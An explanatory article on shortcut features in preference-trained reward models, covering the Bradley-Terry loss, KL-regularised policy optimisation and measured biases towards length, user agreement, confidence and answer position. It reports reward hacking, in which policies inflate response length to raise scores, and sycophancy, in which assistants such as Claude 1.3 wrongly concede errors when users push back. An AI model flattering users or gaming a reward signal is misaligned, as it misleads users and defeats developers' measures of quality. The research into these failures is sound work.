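# Shortcut features in preference-trained reward models, and kernel-invariance methods for removing them

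## What is a preference-based reward model, and what is a shortcut in one?

A preference-based reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, called a score. Developers train it on human judgements about which of two responses is better, then use it in place of human judges while they adjust a language model. They use the score as a proxy because nobody has a formula for a helpful or honest answer. The proxy works well as long as the answers that score highly are ones people would endorse on reflection. Often, the better answers in the training data also share some incidental feature, such as greater length or a more agreeable tone, and the network learns to reward that feature too. Researchers call this a shortcut, or a spurious feature. A language model optimised against the score then produces more of the feature. One family of remedies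 uses kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two inputs are.

Reward models of this kind are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. In current practice, RLHF is one part of a longer process that also includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a maths problem or runs a piece of code. Learned rewards matter most where no such check exists, as with style, tone and the quality of an open-ended answer.

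### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

The training data consist of preference pairs, each containing two responses to the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Suppose a user writes, "I'm pretty sure Sydney is the capital of Australia, right?" One response is short and correctly says that the capital is Canberra. The other is three paragraphs long. It starts by praising the user's knowledge of geography, then agrees that Sydney is the capital and adds some history of the harbour. A careful labeller chooses the short one. Most real pairs are less stark. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who has to write to a professor about a late assignment, where the chosen response is a polite draft and the rejected one is a dismissive reply.

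Labellers disagree with one another and with themselves, so the standard model of their choices is probabilistic. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the Bradley-Terry model sets

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the reward. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Zeng and colleagues trace the formula to the theory of discrete choice, which economists have applied to things like the choice between bus and car. A person perceives the reward of each option plus a random error, and picks whichever comes out higher. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the formula above follows exactly.

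Training then makes the observed labels as probable as possible. The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$, and developers minimise its average over the data set. Suppose the reward model gives the Canberra answer 1.2 and the Sydney answer 0.4. The margin is 0.8, so the model's probability for the label is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the two scores are swapped, the margin is −0.8, the probability falls to 0.31 and the loss rises to 1.17. The swapped pair also has more influence on the network's updates, because the loss has a slope of size 0.69 there, against 0.31 for the correctly ordered pair. Training is therefore driven mostly by pairs that the model ranks wrongly or only just ranks correctly. The loss doesn't depend on the reason for the label, so any change to the network that widens the margins lowers it, whether the change comes from better recognition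 of facts or from a count of words.

### From a score to a policy

The language model that developers optimise against the reward is called the policy, written $\pi$, and the model it starts from is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second, the KL penalty, grows as the policy's probabilities for responses move away from those of the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

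The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, regardless of whether the move improves the answers. Suppose a flawed reward model has the Australian pair the wrong way round, with 1.2 for the flattering answer and 0.4 for the correct one, and the reference policy produces each half the time. The average score is 0.8. A policy that gives the flattering answer 90% of the time averages 1.12, a gain of 0.32, at a KL distance of 0.37. With $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is about 0.04, which is less than the gain, so the objective favours the shift. With $\beta = 1$ the penalty is 0.37, which is more than the gain, so it doesn't. A shift of the same size towards the correct answer would incur exactly the same penalty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between true quality and score the proxy gap. Reward hacking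 happens when optimisation moves the policy towards responses that score well but are in fact worse.

Another way to use a reward is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The developer draws N responses from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 1.8 for N = 16.

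Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry loss with $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. This quantity is the policy's implicit reward, and it is high for responses that the policy is more likely to produce than the reference policy is.

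### What the pairs leave open

Add 5 to both scores in the Australian pair and the margin is still 0.8. In general, take any function $f$ of the prompt alone and replace $r(x,y)$ by $r(x,y) + f(x)$. The new margin is

$$\big(r(x,y_c) + f(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_r) + f(x)\big) = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r),$$

so the offset cancels, and no quantity of preference pairs can determine it. This is a standard property of the model, which *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) treats as a failure of identifiability: different rewards imply the same choice probabilities. The usual cure is an extra convention. One can fix the reward of a reference response, or, as Rafailov and colleagues report of earlier work, normalise the scores to average zero for every prompt.

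The offset doesn't change the best policy, because it adds the same amount to the reward for every response to a given prompt and so only shifts the objective by a constant. DPO relies on this. Its implicit reward differs from an ordinary one by a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels in the margin between two responses.

The offset makes reward models harder to measure, because a response that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that when scores from many prompts are pooled and regressed on features such as length, the offset can also change the coefficients, even though it has no effect on the optimised policy. They also warn that doubling every score preserves all rankings but has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$, so two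 reward models that rank every pair the same way can still produce different policies.

### Shortcuts

The idea of a shortcut came to reward models from research on classifiers, much of it on images. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location instead of shape. The same problem occurs with ordinary photographs. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a classifier that detects grass does well on most pictures of cows but fails on a cow on a beach. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision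 rule that succeeds on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically, which it calls out-of-distribution data.

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025), which introduced the kernel-based remedy PRISM, applies the definition of a shortcut to rewards. It divides the features of a prompt and response into $z_g$, the qualities people mean to reward, and $z_s$, spurious attributes such as verbosity or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An ideal reward depends only on $z_g$, but a trained one may also depend on $z_s$ if $z_s$ helps predict the labels.

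A toy reward shows why the labels may fail to prevent this. Let $g$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, let $s$ be 1 for a long, flattering response and 0 for a short, plain one, and let $r = a g + b s$. Suppose every chosen response in the training pairs is correct, long and flattering, and every rejected one is wrong, short and plain. The margin is then $a + b$ in every pair. A reward with $a = 2$ and $b = 0$ depends only on correctness, and one with $a = 0$ and $b = 2$ depends only on length and flattery, but both have a margin of 2 and therefore the same loss. On the Australian pair the margin is $a - b$, which is 2 for the first reward and −2 for the second. Adding more training pairs of the same kind would not distinguish the two rewards, because that requires pairs in which correctness does not vary together with length and flattery. Real data sets contain some of those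 pairs, but how many depends on how people collected the data.

The failure shows up as a drop in pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Suppose labellers chose the longer response in 70% of the training pairs, and a reward model scores responses by length alone. Its accuracy is 70% on the training pairs and about 70% on held-out pairs from the same data, which looks like ordinary, mediocre performance. Accuracy falls to 50% on pairs where length has no connection to the label, and to 30% on pairs where labellers chose the shorter response 70% of the time. Ye and colleagues describe the failure as accuracy far lower out of distribution than in distribution, provided the intended features have the same distribution in both data sets, so that only the link between $z_s$ and the label has changed.

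That condition is hard to meet with real text. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested language models on whether one sentence follows from another. In this task, a large overlap in words between the two sentences is a well-known shortcut to "yes". On sentences with high overlap where the right answer was "no", the same model scored 56.2% on one test set and 93.6% on another. The harder set also contained grammatical constructions that were rare in the training data, so part of the gap may be unrelated to overlap. A drop in accuracy on unfamiliar data is therefore a reason to suspect a shortcut, but it does not measure one.

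### Features that are only partly spurious

The weakest part of the definition is the division between intended and spurious features, which it takes for granted. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder", and *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) notes that people often invoke spurious correlations without formally defining them.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature that are both called "spurious". The director's name in a film review is irrelevant to whether the review is favourable, so changing the name doesn't change the verdict. The word "not" doesn't settle the verdict alone, but a reader needs it to understand the review correctly. A good model should therefore ignore the name but must use the "not". When the researchers removed a feature of the second kind from a model's internal representation, performance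 fell significantly.

Length looks much more like "not" than like the director's name. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) propose that the judged quality of a response has one component that doesn't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and another that does, the amount of information. They had GPT-4 compare altered responses with its own ordinary answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But an answer pasted three times over lost to the single copy, and answers padded with broad, unrelated detail also lost to the ordinary ones. Extra words helped when they added information. The judge was a language model, so the result doesn't show that human labellers or reward models behave the same way, though it's hard to believe that people are indifferent to information. *Bias Fitting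 to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length bias, leaves open whether the correlation between length and preference should be zero, and notes that users sometimes explicitly ask for a longer answer.

Suppose we add a third response to the Australian example, a long and correct one explaining that the country settled on Canberra as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. Some users would prefer this to the one-line correction, and a labeller who chooses it has made no mistake. Removing all sensitivity to length from a reward model could therefore remove something useful on this new pair, even though it would remove only an error on the original pair.

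Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are held fixed. Length generally counts as relevant under this definition because longer answers can be more comprehensive, even though length also correlates with hedging and sycophancy. Whether a feature is spurious depends on which other features are on the list, so length might become spurious if a good measure of information were added. The definition also refers to the true reward, which nobody observes, so preference data alone can't fully settle which features are spurious. Lamparth and colleagues note that, in practice, choosing to remove a feature means declaring it spurious.

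A narrower target avoids some of this. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) require only that length make no difference when correctness is held fixed. They test this on school maths problems, where a correct solution can be stretched from about 170 words to nearly 480 without becoming wrong. A reward model passes if it ranks the correct solution above an incorrect one equally often in both versions. The test catches bias both for and against length, which matters because some recent reward models penalise verbosity so heavily that a concise wrong answer can outscore a long correct one. It works because a maths answer is right or wrong whatever its length, but advice and essays usually have no comparable quantity to hold fixed.

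## Which shortcuts do reward models learn, and why?

Reward models learn shortcuts because any feature that helps predict the labels lowers the Bradley-Terry loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes reward model training as logistic regression on score differences.

Labellers can introduce shortcut features. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that they judge under time pressure and may prefer a longer response because it appears more helpful, or a confident one even when it is wrong. But a shortcut can also arise from labels that contain no errors, as a small calculation shows.

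### How a correlation enters the score

Suppose the chosen response is the longer of the two in 60% of training pairs, and the model can detect only which response is longer. All it can do is add a bonus $m$ to the longer one's score. The margin is then $m$ in 60% of pairs and $-m$ in the rest, so the average loss is

$$L(m) = -0.6\log\sigma(m) - 0.4\log\sigma(-m).$$

The slope of this function is $\sigma(m) - 0.6$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = 0.6$, which gives $m = \log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The average loss there is 0.673, compared with 0.693 with no bonus. The improvement is small, but nothing in the loss counteracts it.

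Now suppose the labellers always choose the better response, which is longer in 60% of pairs. Besides length, the model has a rough quality check that picks the better response in 80% of pairs, and the check's mistakes are unrelated to length. The best score then gives a bonus of $\log(0.8/0.2)$, about 1.39, to the response the check picks, and the same 0.41 as before to the longer one. Length gets a bonus because it carries some information about quality that the check misses, so it would add nothing if the check were perfect.

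The length bonus matters most where the model is bad at judging quality. On a subject where the quality check is right only 55% of the time, the response it favors gets a bonus of $\log(0.55/0.45)$, about 0.20. That is less than the length bonus of 0.41, so the longer response wins whatever the result of the check.

As with the toy reward in the previous section, more data of the same kind doesn't remove the shortcut, but only makes the estimate of it more precise. In the first example, a 95% confidence interval for the length bonus runs from about 0.28 to 0.53 with 1,000 pairs, and from 0.39 to 0.42 with 100,000. Changing the share of pairs in which the longer response wins would change the bonus. At 50% the bonus disappears, and at 45% it becomes a penalty of 0.20, so developers who filter their data to remove a preference for length can overshoot and create a preference for brevity.

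What a reward model learns also depends on the rejected responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* considers a data set in which every rejected response is obviously bad. A reward model trained on such data may learn crude preferences about format or refusals, but nothing about subtle differences in truthfulness, because no pair's ranking depends on them.

### Length

Chosen responses tend to be longer than rejected ones. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set of legal questions at three levels of difficulty with responses from roughly 30 language models, reports that chosen responses were on average 3% longer on questions of legal knowledge, 18% longer on questions of understanding and 48% longer on questions that called for analysis. These averages don't show how often the longer response was chosen, and a longer legal analysis may well be more complete. They also describe a test set,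 not training data. A reward model trained on similar pairs could still learn to favor longer responses, especially for analysis.

Fein and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of what reward models have learned, testing five models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which applies the same training pipeline to different base language models: an 8-billion-parameter Llama, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI and also builds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on the DeBERTa network. The five differ greatly in general ability. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the Skywork model built on Llama scored 89.4% and the DeBERTa model 26.4%.

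The maths problems in their length test come from GSM8K. The first two columns below show the percentage of problems on which the correct solution, in its concise or verbose version, scored higher than an incorrect one. The other two show the correlation between score and length on ordinary responses, first across all the prompts in RewardBench 2 and then among 64 responses to the same prompt from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions.

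| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins (%) | Verbose correct solution wins (%) | Correlation with length, across prompts | Correlation with length, within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

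On the maths problems, the bias changes sign between the old model and the new ones. DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when both were short, but it picked the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was long. The calculation above predicts this pattern for a model with a poor check on quality. All four newer models did worse on the verbose solutions, by 7.5 points for Skywork-Llama-8B and by 25 for the Allen Institute's model. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for verbosity. This is plausible, but they didn't retrain a model on uncurated data to confirm it.

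Across prompts, all five models give higher scores to longer responses, including the four that penalised long maths solutions. Part of this correlation may come from the prompts, since the loss leaves each prompt's baseline score undetermined and some prompts call for longer answers than others. Correlations within a prompt avoid that problem and are much smaller. When Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 solutions to each maths problem, the correlation between score and length within a problem was 0.30 for DeBERTa and between −0.02 and 0.03 for the newer models.

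So the newer models' scores vary little with natural differences in length among maths solutions, but the models give lower scores to solutions that another model has stretched to nearly three times their original length. The penalty might be for the length itself or for the padding. Either way, these models do not generally score short responses higher.

### Agreement with the user

Research on sycophancy in preference data goes back to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, they first tested five finished assistants by asking factual questions and then replying that the answer didn't seem right. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, a user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in LLaMA 2.

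"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human preferences could be responsible for sycophancy, using 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated beliefs. A logistic regression using only these coarse features predicted 71.3% of human choices in held-out pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the full text (around 72%). The similar accuracy doesn't prove that the large model relied on the same features.

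Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive, and the data also favoured truthful responses. With the other features equal, a single feature changed the probability of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. Winning 56% of the time instead of 50% corresponds to a bonus of $\log(0.56/0.44)$, or 0.24, a little over half the length bonus in the 60% example. Sharma and colleagues also found that both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written response that confirmed a user's mistake over one that corrected it.

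Later measurements suggest that the effect in the data is smaller and more dependent on context. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred responses than in rejected ones in four data sets. The paper's own study covers HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

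This last result suggests how a reward model could become sycophantic without much flattery in its training data. If users are usually right when labellers reward agreement, agreement predicts the label well in training. But when a user is wrong, a reward model that has learned to favour agreement will favour the wrong answer.

Fein and colleagues tested that situation using only questions on which a reward model gave its highest score to the right answer. They then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt and measured how often the model favoured it. When the suggestion was wrong, Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured it 24% of the time, Skywork-Llama-8B 31%, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B 43%, the Allen Institute's model 58% and DeBERTa 63%. These errors are hard to attribute to the difficulty of the questions, since each model had ranked the right answer first without the suggestion.

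Correctness still made a large difference with Skywork-Qwen-8B, where correct suggestions won 96% of the time and wrong ones 24%, but it made almost none with DeBERTa, where correct suggestions won 60% of the time and wrong ones 63%. The rates also varied by subject. For Skywork-Llama-8B, a wrong suggestion won on 12% of questions from PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options, and on 51% of multiple-choice maths questions.

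Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each reward model's internal activations to distinguish agreement with a correct claim from agreement with an incorrect one. The classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Equivalent classifiers for length scored 0.84 or more. The models seem to represent both types of agreement in much the same way, which makes it harder to remove the harmful type without losing the other.

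### Expressed confidence

A hedge is appropriate when an answer may be wrong. Fein and colleagues therefore hold that a reward model should score plain correct answers at least as high as hedged correct ones, both above any wrong answer, and plain wrong answers lowest. They tested this by starting answers from four question sets with a stock phrase saying that the assistant isn't entirely sure.

The models mostly failed to score hedged wrong answers above plain ones. On multiple-choice maths, DeBERTa scored the hedged version higher 27% of the time, and the four newer models did so no more than 6% of the time. The one exception among the twenty combinations of model and question set was the Allen Institute's model on PlausibleQA, which scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time.

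More seriously, the phrase could make a reward model score a right answer below a wrong one. Accuracy fell by 23 points on average when only the correct answer contained the hedge. The drop was 9 points for DeBERTa and between 23 and 31 for the newer models. DeBERTa started with lower accuracy and so had less room to fall, but these figures give no sign that better reward models avoid the bias. Skywork-Llama-8B, the strongest of the five on RewardBench 2, scored a hedged right answer above an unhedged wrong one on only 27% of the maths questions.

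Skywork-Llama-8B favoured direct answers almost regardless of whether it could tell that they were right. On maths questions, it preferred the plain version of the right answer every time, whether or not it ranked the question correctly. A preference for directness would be easier to defend if it weakened on questions that the model gets wrong. The Allen Institute's model came closer to this on PlausibleQA, where it preferred the plain version 85% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 24% of the time on those it ranked incorrectly.

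Fein and colleagues also labelled correct answers as "low", "medium" or "high" confidence and checked whether the label that a reward model scored highest correlated with the model's own accuracy. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect match, ranged from zero for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B. The hedging test used one fixed phrase, so the size of the penalty might differ for more natural expressions of doubt. A penalty for hedging is what one would expect if labellers reward confidence.

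### Answer position

Fein and colleagues put several possible answers in the prompt, moved the correct one through the list, and measured how accuracy changed. This effect of order differs from a preference for whichever response a labeller saw first, which a reward model can't have because it scores one response at a time.

On multiple-choice maths, the standard deviation of accuracy across answer positions A to D was 28 points for DeBERTa and 8 to 17 for the newer models. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it was 15 points for DeBERTa and at most 5 for the newer models. When the options appeared in a running sentence, DeBERTa did better if the correct one came last, and the newer models generally did better if it came first.

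Some of this position bias probably comes from the language model that developers start from, before any preference training. Fein and colleagues note that developers rarely train reward models on multiple-choice material, so the preference labels would seldom have linked an option's position to a win. The three Skywork models also went through the same training pipeline, yet their biases differed. With the options in a sentence, the gap in accuracy between first and last position on the maths questions was 4 points for the model built on the smallest Qwen, 8 for the one built on the larger Qwen and 24 for the one built on Llama. On BigBench, a mixed collection of reasoning tasks, the order was reversed, with gaps of 21, 10 and 0 points. If the preference data were the only cause, the three models' results should have been more alike.

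### The style of a particular model

Language models wrote most of the responses in recent preference data, and each has recognisable habits of phrasing. If labellers tend to prefer one model's answers, a reward model can lower its loss by learning to recognise that model's style.

Fein and colleagues looked for this with ten open language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For 4,800 responses by 24 models, they calculated how probable each response was under each of the ten, then subtracted the median for the other nine. A high value means the text is unusually typical of that model, not just easy to predict in general. They then correlated these values with the reward models' scores.

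The correlations between reward scores and model style had an average size of only about 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The correlation of 0.37, for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, was the largest overall. The reward models didn't simply favour their own base models. Skywork-Qwen-8B builds on Qwen3-8B, but its scores had a correlation of just 0.06 with that model's style.

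The test doesn't hold quality constant. Text that resembles the output of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct might score well because it is better on average than the other text in the sample. The result is consistent with a shortcut, but a preference for good answers could explain some of the correlation.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied the question through training, using two human preference data sets, PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. In PRISM, which is unrelated to the kernel method of the same name, users in 38 countries rated responses from 21 language models. A single Llama model wrote every response in the English part of Community Alignment.

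For each collection, they trained the same small, 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 different subsets. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of these runs and absent from the other 5. They measured how much the model depends on having seen a particular pair by taking the difference between its average probability for the correct label in the runs that included the pair and in those that didn't. The researchers then described every response with 84 features, added the collections' information about users and models, and fitted a regression to find which of these predicted success on seen and unseen pairs.

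In the 21-model collection, the strongest predictor was which model wrote each response, ahead of length and tone. When a less popular model's response had won, the reward models did somewhat worse on training pairs and much worse on unseen pairs. They had apparently learned which models usually win, then memorised individual exceptions.

Whether this is a shortcut is debatable, because a preference for the style of a good model will often lead to the right choice. The raters were fairly consistent about which of the 21 models they liked, and the reward models' ranking closely matched theirs. The preference misleads when a good model gives a bad answer, or when a new model writes well in an unfamiliar style. The experiment covered only the first situation, because the unseen pairs came from new users of the same 21 models. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore recommend that benchmarks hold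 out whole models or groups of users. They studied individual models and didn't test whether a reward model can recognise the company behind a response.

### Habits of a data set, and the exceptions to them

Community Alignment offers no differences between models to exploit, and there the regression singled out raters with no more than secondary education. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from this group. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the group did not differ from the other raters in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. Unlike the other raters, however, almost everyone in the group had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at less educated people.

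They conclude that the reward models had memorised a trait of these users from their prompts and choices. In the abstract they call this "user sampling strategy", meaning how the raters were recruited, not how many pairs each one supplied. This conclusion is an inference, and a simpler explanation is that people in the second wave may have had different preferences, and since they were only about an eighth of the raters, the models may have learned mostly from everyone else. Under both explanations, a reward model's accuracy depends on who labelled its data, but only the first involves a shortcut.

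The same study uses a regression to roughly rank the more familiar groups of features by their average influence on success with unseen pairs. In the 21-model collection, this influence was 0.44 for model identity, 0.36 for length and complexity, and 0.25 for a group of behaviours that includes compliance and refusal. Tone had less influence, at 0.14 for emotion and 0.05 for politeness. In Community Alignment, emotion was close to length and complexity, at 0.17 against 0.20, and politeness was 0.07. There is less evidence on format. Bullet points and similar features appeared in many parts of Community Alignment, but particularly in pairs on which the reward models did badly whether or not they had trained on them, so format doesn't seem to reliably predict the right label in that collection.

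Sycophancy scored just 0.04 and 0.02, which seems to conflict with the results of Fein and colleagues. This is partly because the scores average over all pairs, and only a minority of pairs differ in how far the responses go along with the user. The models in this study also did markedly worse on unseen pairs where only the chosen response accepted the user's framing without question, which suggests that they tended to disfavour such responses. Fein and colleagues had users assert specific answers to factual questions, whereas these conversations were free-form and often about values or controversial subjects. A reward model could favour agreement in the first setting and not in the second, and a single sycophancy score would not show the difference.

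Length and compliance gave the clearest results. The reward models did well on unseen pairs when the longer or more compliant response had won, and poorly when the shorter response or a refusal had won. The gap was smaller on pairs from their training data because they had memorised many of the exceptions. In the 21-model collection, the pairs that depended most on memorisation often had very short winning responses, some of them a single word.

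The main reward models were small, and their accuracy on unseen pairs was only 63% in one collection and 69% in the other, which limits how far these results generalise. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model on the 21-model collection gave similar results, but the best current reward models are larger than that. Language models supplied many of the feature labels, and the regression shows associations, not causes.

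The pattern still explains why a low training loss is poor evidence that a reward model has no shortcut. A network can keep the rule that longer responses win and still reach a low loss by memorising each pair that breaks it. It has no memorised exceptions for new responses, so it applies the rule to them.

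## How does a shortcut in the reward become reward hacking in the policy?

A reward model that favours long responses affects a language model's output only when developers use it to select responses or train the model. How much longer the responses become depends on both the reward model and the strength of the optimisation. A bias that is barely visible in preference pairs can have a large effect on the policy's responses.

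### The exponential tilt

For any one prompt, the usual objective (the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence) has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerators over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$, and substitute it into the objective:

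$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by the exponential of the score divided by $\beta$, then rescales the results to sum to one.

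The reward model in the previous section was trained on pairs in which the longer response won 60% of the time, and it gave longer responses a bonus of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. Suppose the reference policy writes long and short responses equally often, and they score the same apart from this bonus. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of a long response become $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the policy now writes a long response 98% of the time.

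Length is really a matter of degree. Let $u$ be a response's length in standard deviations above the reference policy's average, suppose $u$ follows a normal distribution, and let the reward contain a term $wu$, with everything else in the reward independent of length. The tilted distribution of length is then

$$e^{-u^2/2}\,e^{wu/\beta} \;\propto\; e^{-\frac{1}{2}(u - w/\beta)^2},$$

which is the same bell curve moved up by $w/\beta$ standard deviations. With $w = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a standard deviation of 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), responses grow by 200 tokens on average.

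The same bias looks minor in the training data. Two random responses from the reference policy differ in length by 1.13 standard deviations on average, which adds only 0.23 to the reward margin. If the two are otherwise equally good, labellers whose choices follow this reward pick the longer one 55.6% of the time, and chosen responses average about 20 tokens longer than rejected ones. In this simple model, the policy's growth in length is roughly this gap in tokens divided by $\beta$. The bonus has little effect on pair accuracy because it is small compared with the randomness in the labels, which has a scale of about 1 in the Bradley-Terry model. It can still change the policy's behaviour a lot, because that depends on the bonus's size relative to $\beta$, which is often much smaller than 1.

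The tilt amplifies real quality by the same rule. But quality often has a ceiling, since an answer can't be more than correct, and once nearly all responses reach it, only features like length can keep increasing. The 200-token figure only illustrates the effect, because real lengths aren't normally distributed and training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

Best-of-N sampling produces a weaker version of this effect. If score and length are jointly normal, the selected response is longer than average by $\rho\, e_N$ standard deviations, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and length and $e_N$ is the expected largest value among N standard normal draws, 1.77 for N = 16. Suppose $w$ is again 0.2 and the rest of the score has a standard deviation of 1. Then $\rho$ is about 0.2 and best-of-16 adds 35 tokens. Even N = 1,000 adds only 64, since the developer can choose only among responses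 that the reference policy writes. But most of the difference from the tilted policy comes from the amount of optimisation. If $\beta$ were 0.53, the tilted policy would be about as far from the reference policy in KL as best-of-16 is, and its responses would be only 38 tokens longer than average.

### How much of the gain was length?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in 7-billion-parameter Llama models. They used three data sets: WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (conversations labelled according to the prompts used to generate them). For each data set, they trained a reward model and then optimised a policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

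To separate the effect of length from other effects, they sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. Improvement within a band can't come from a shift to longer responses. They also trained policies without a reward model, using only a reward that rose as the response approached a target length. The win rates below compare each policy with the model before reinforcement learning, with language models simulating human judges.

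| Data set | Longer response chosen in training pairs (%) | Mean tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length (%) | Win rate, learned reward (%) | Win rate, length-only reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7 | 100 → 230 | 2 | 58 | 56 |
| Stack | 59.6 | 203 → 257 | 53 | 58 | 59 |
| RLCD | 63.1 | 59 → 94 | 27 | 63 | 64 |

The WebGPT result is close to the calculation above. Choosing the longer response is right only 55.7% of the time, yet responses more than doubled in length. Almost none of the improvement in score remained when responses of similar length were compared. A larger share remained for Stack, perhaps partly because the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit.

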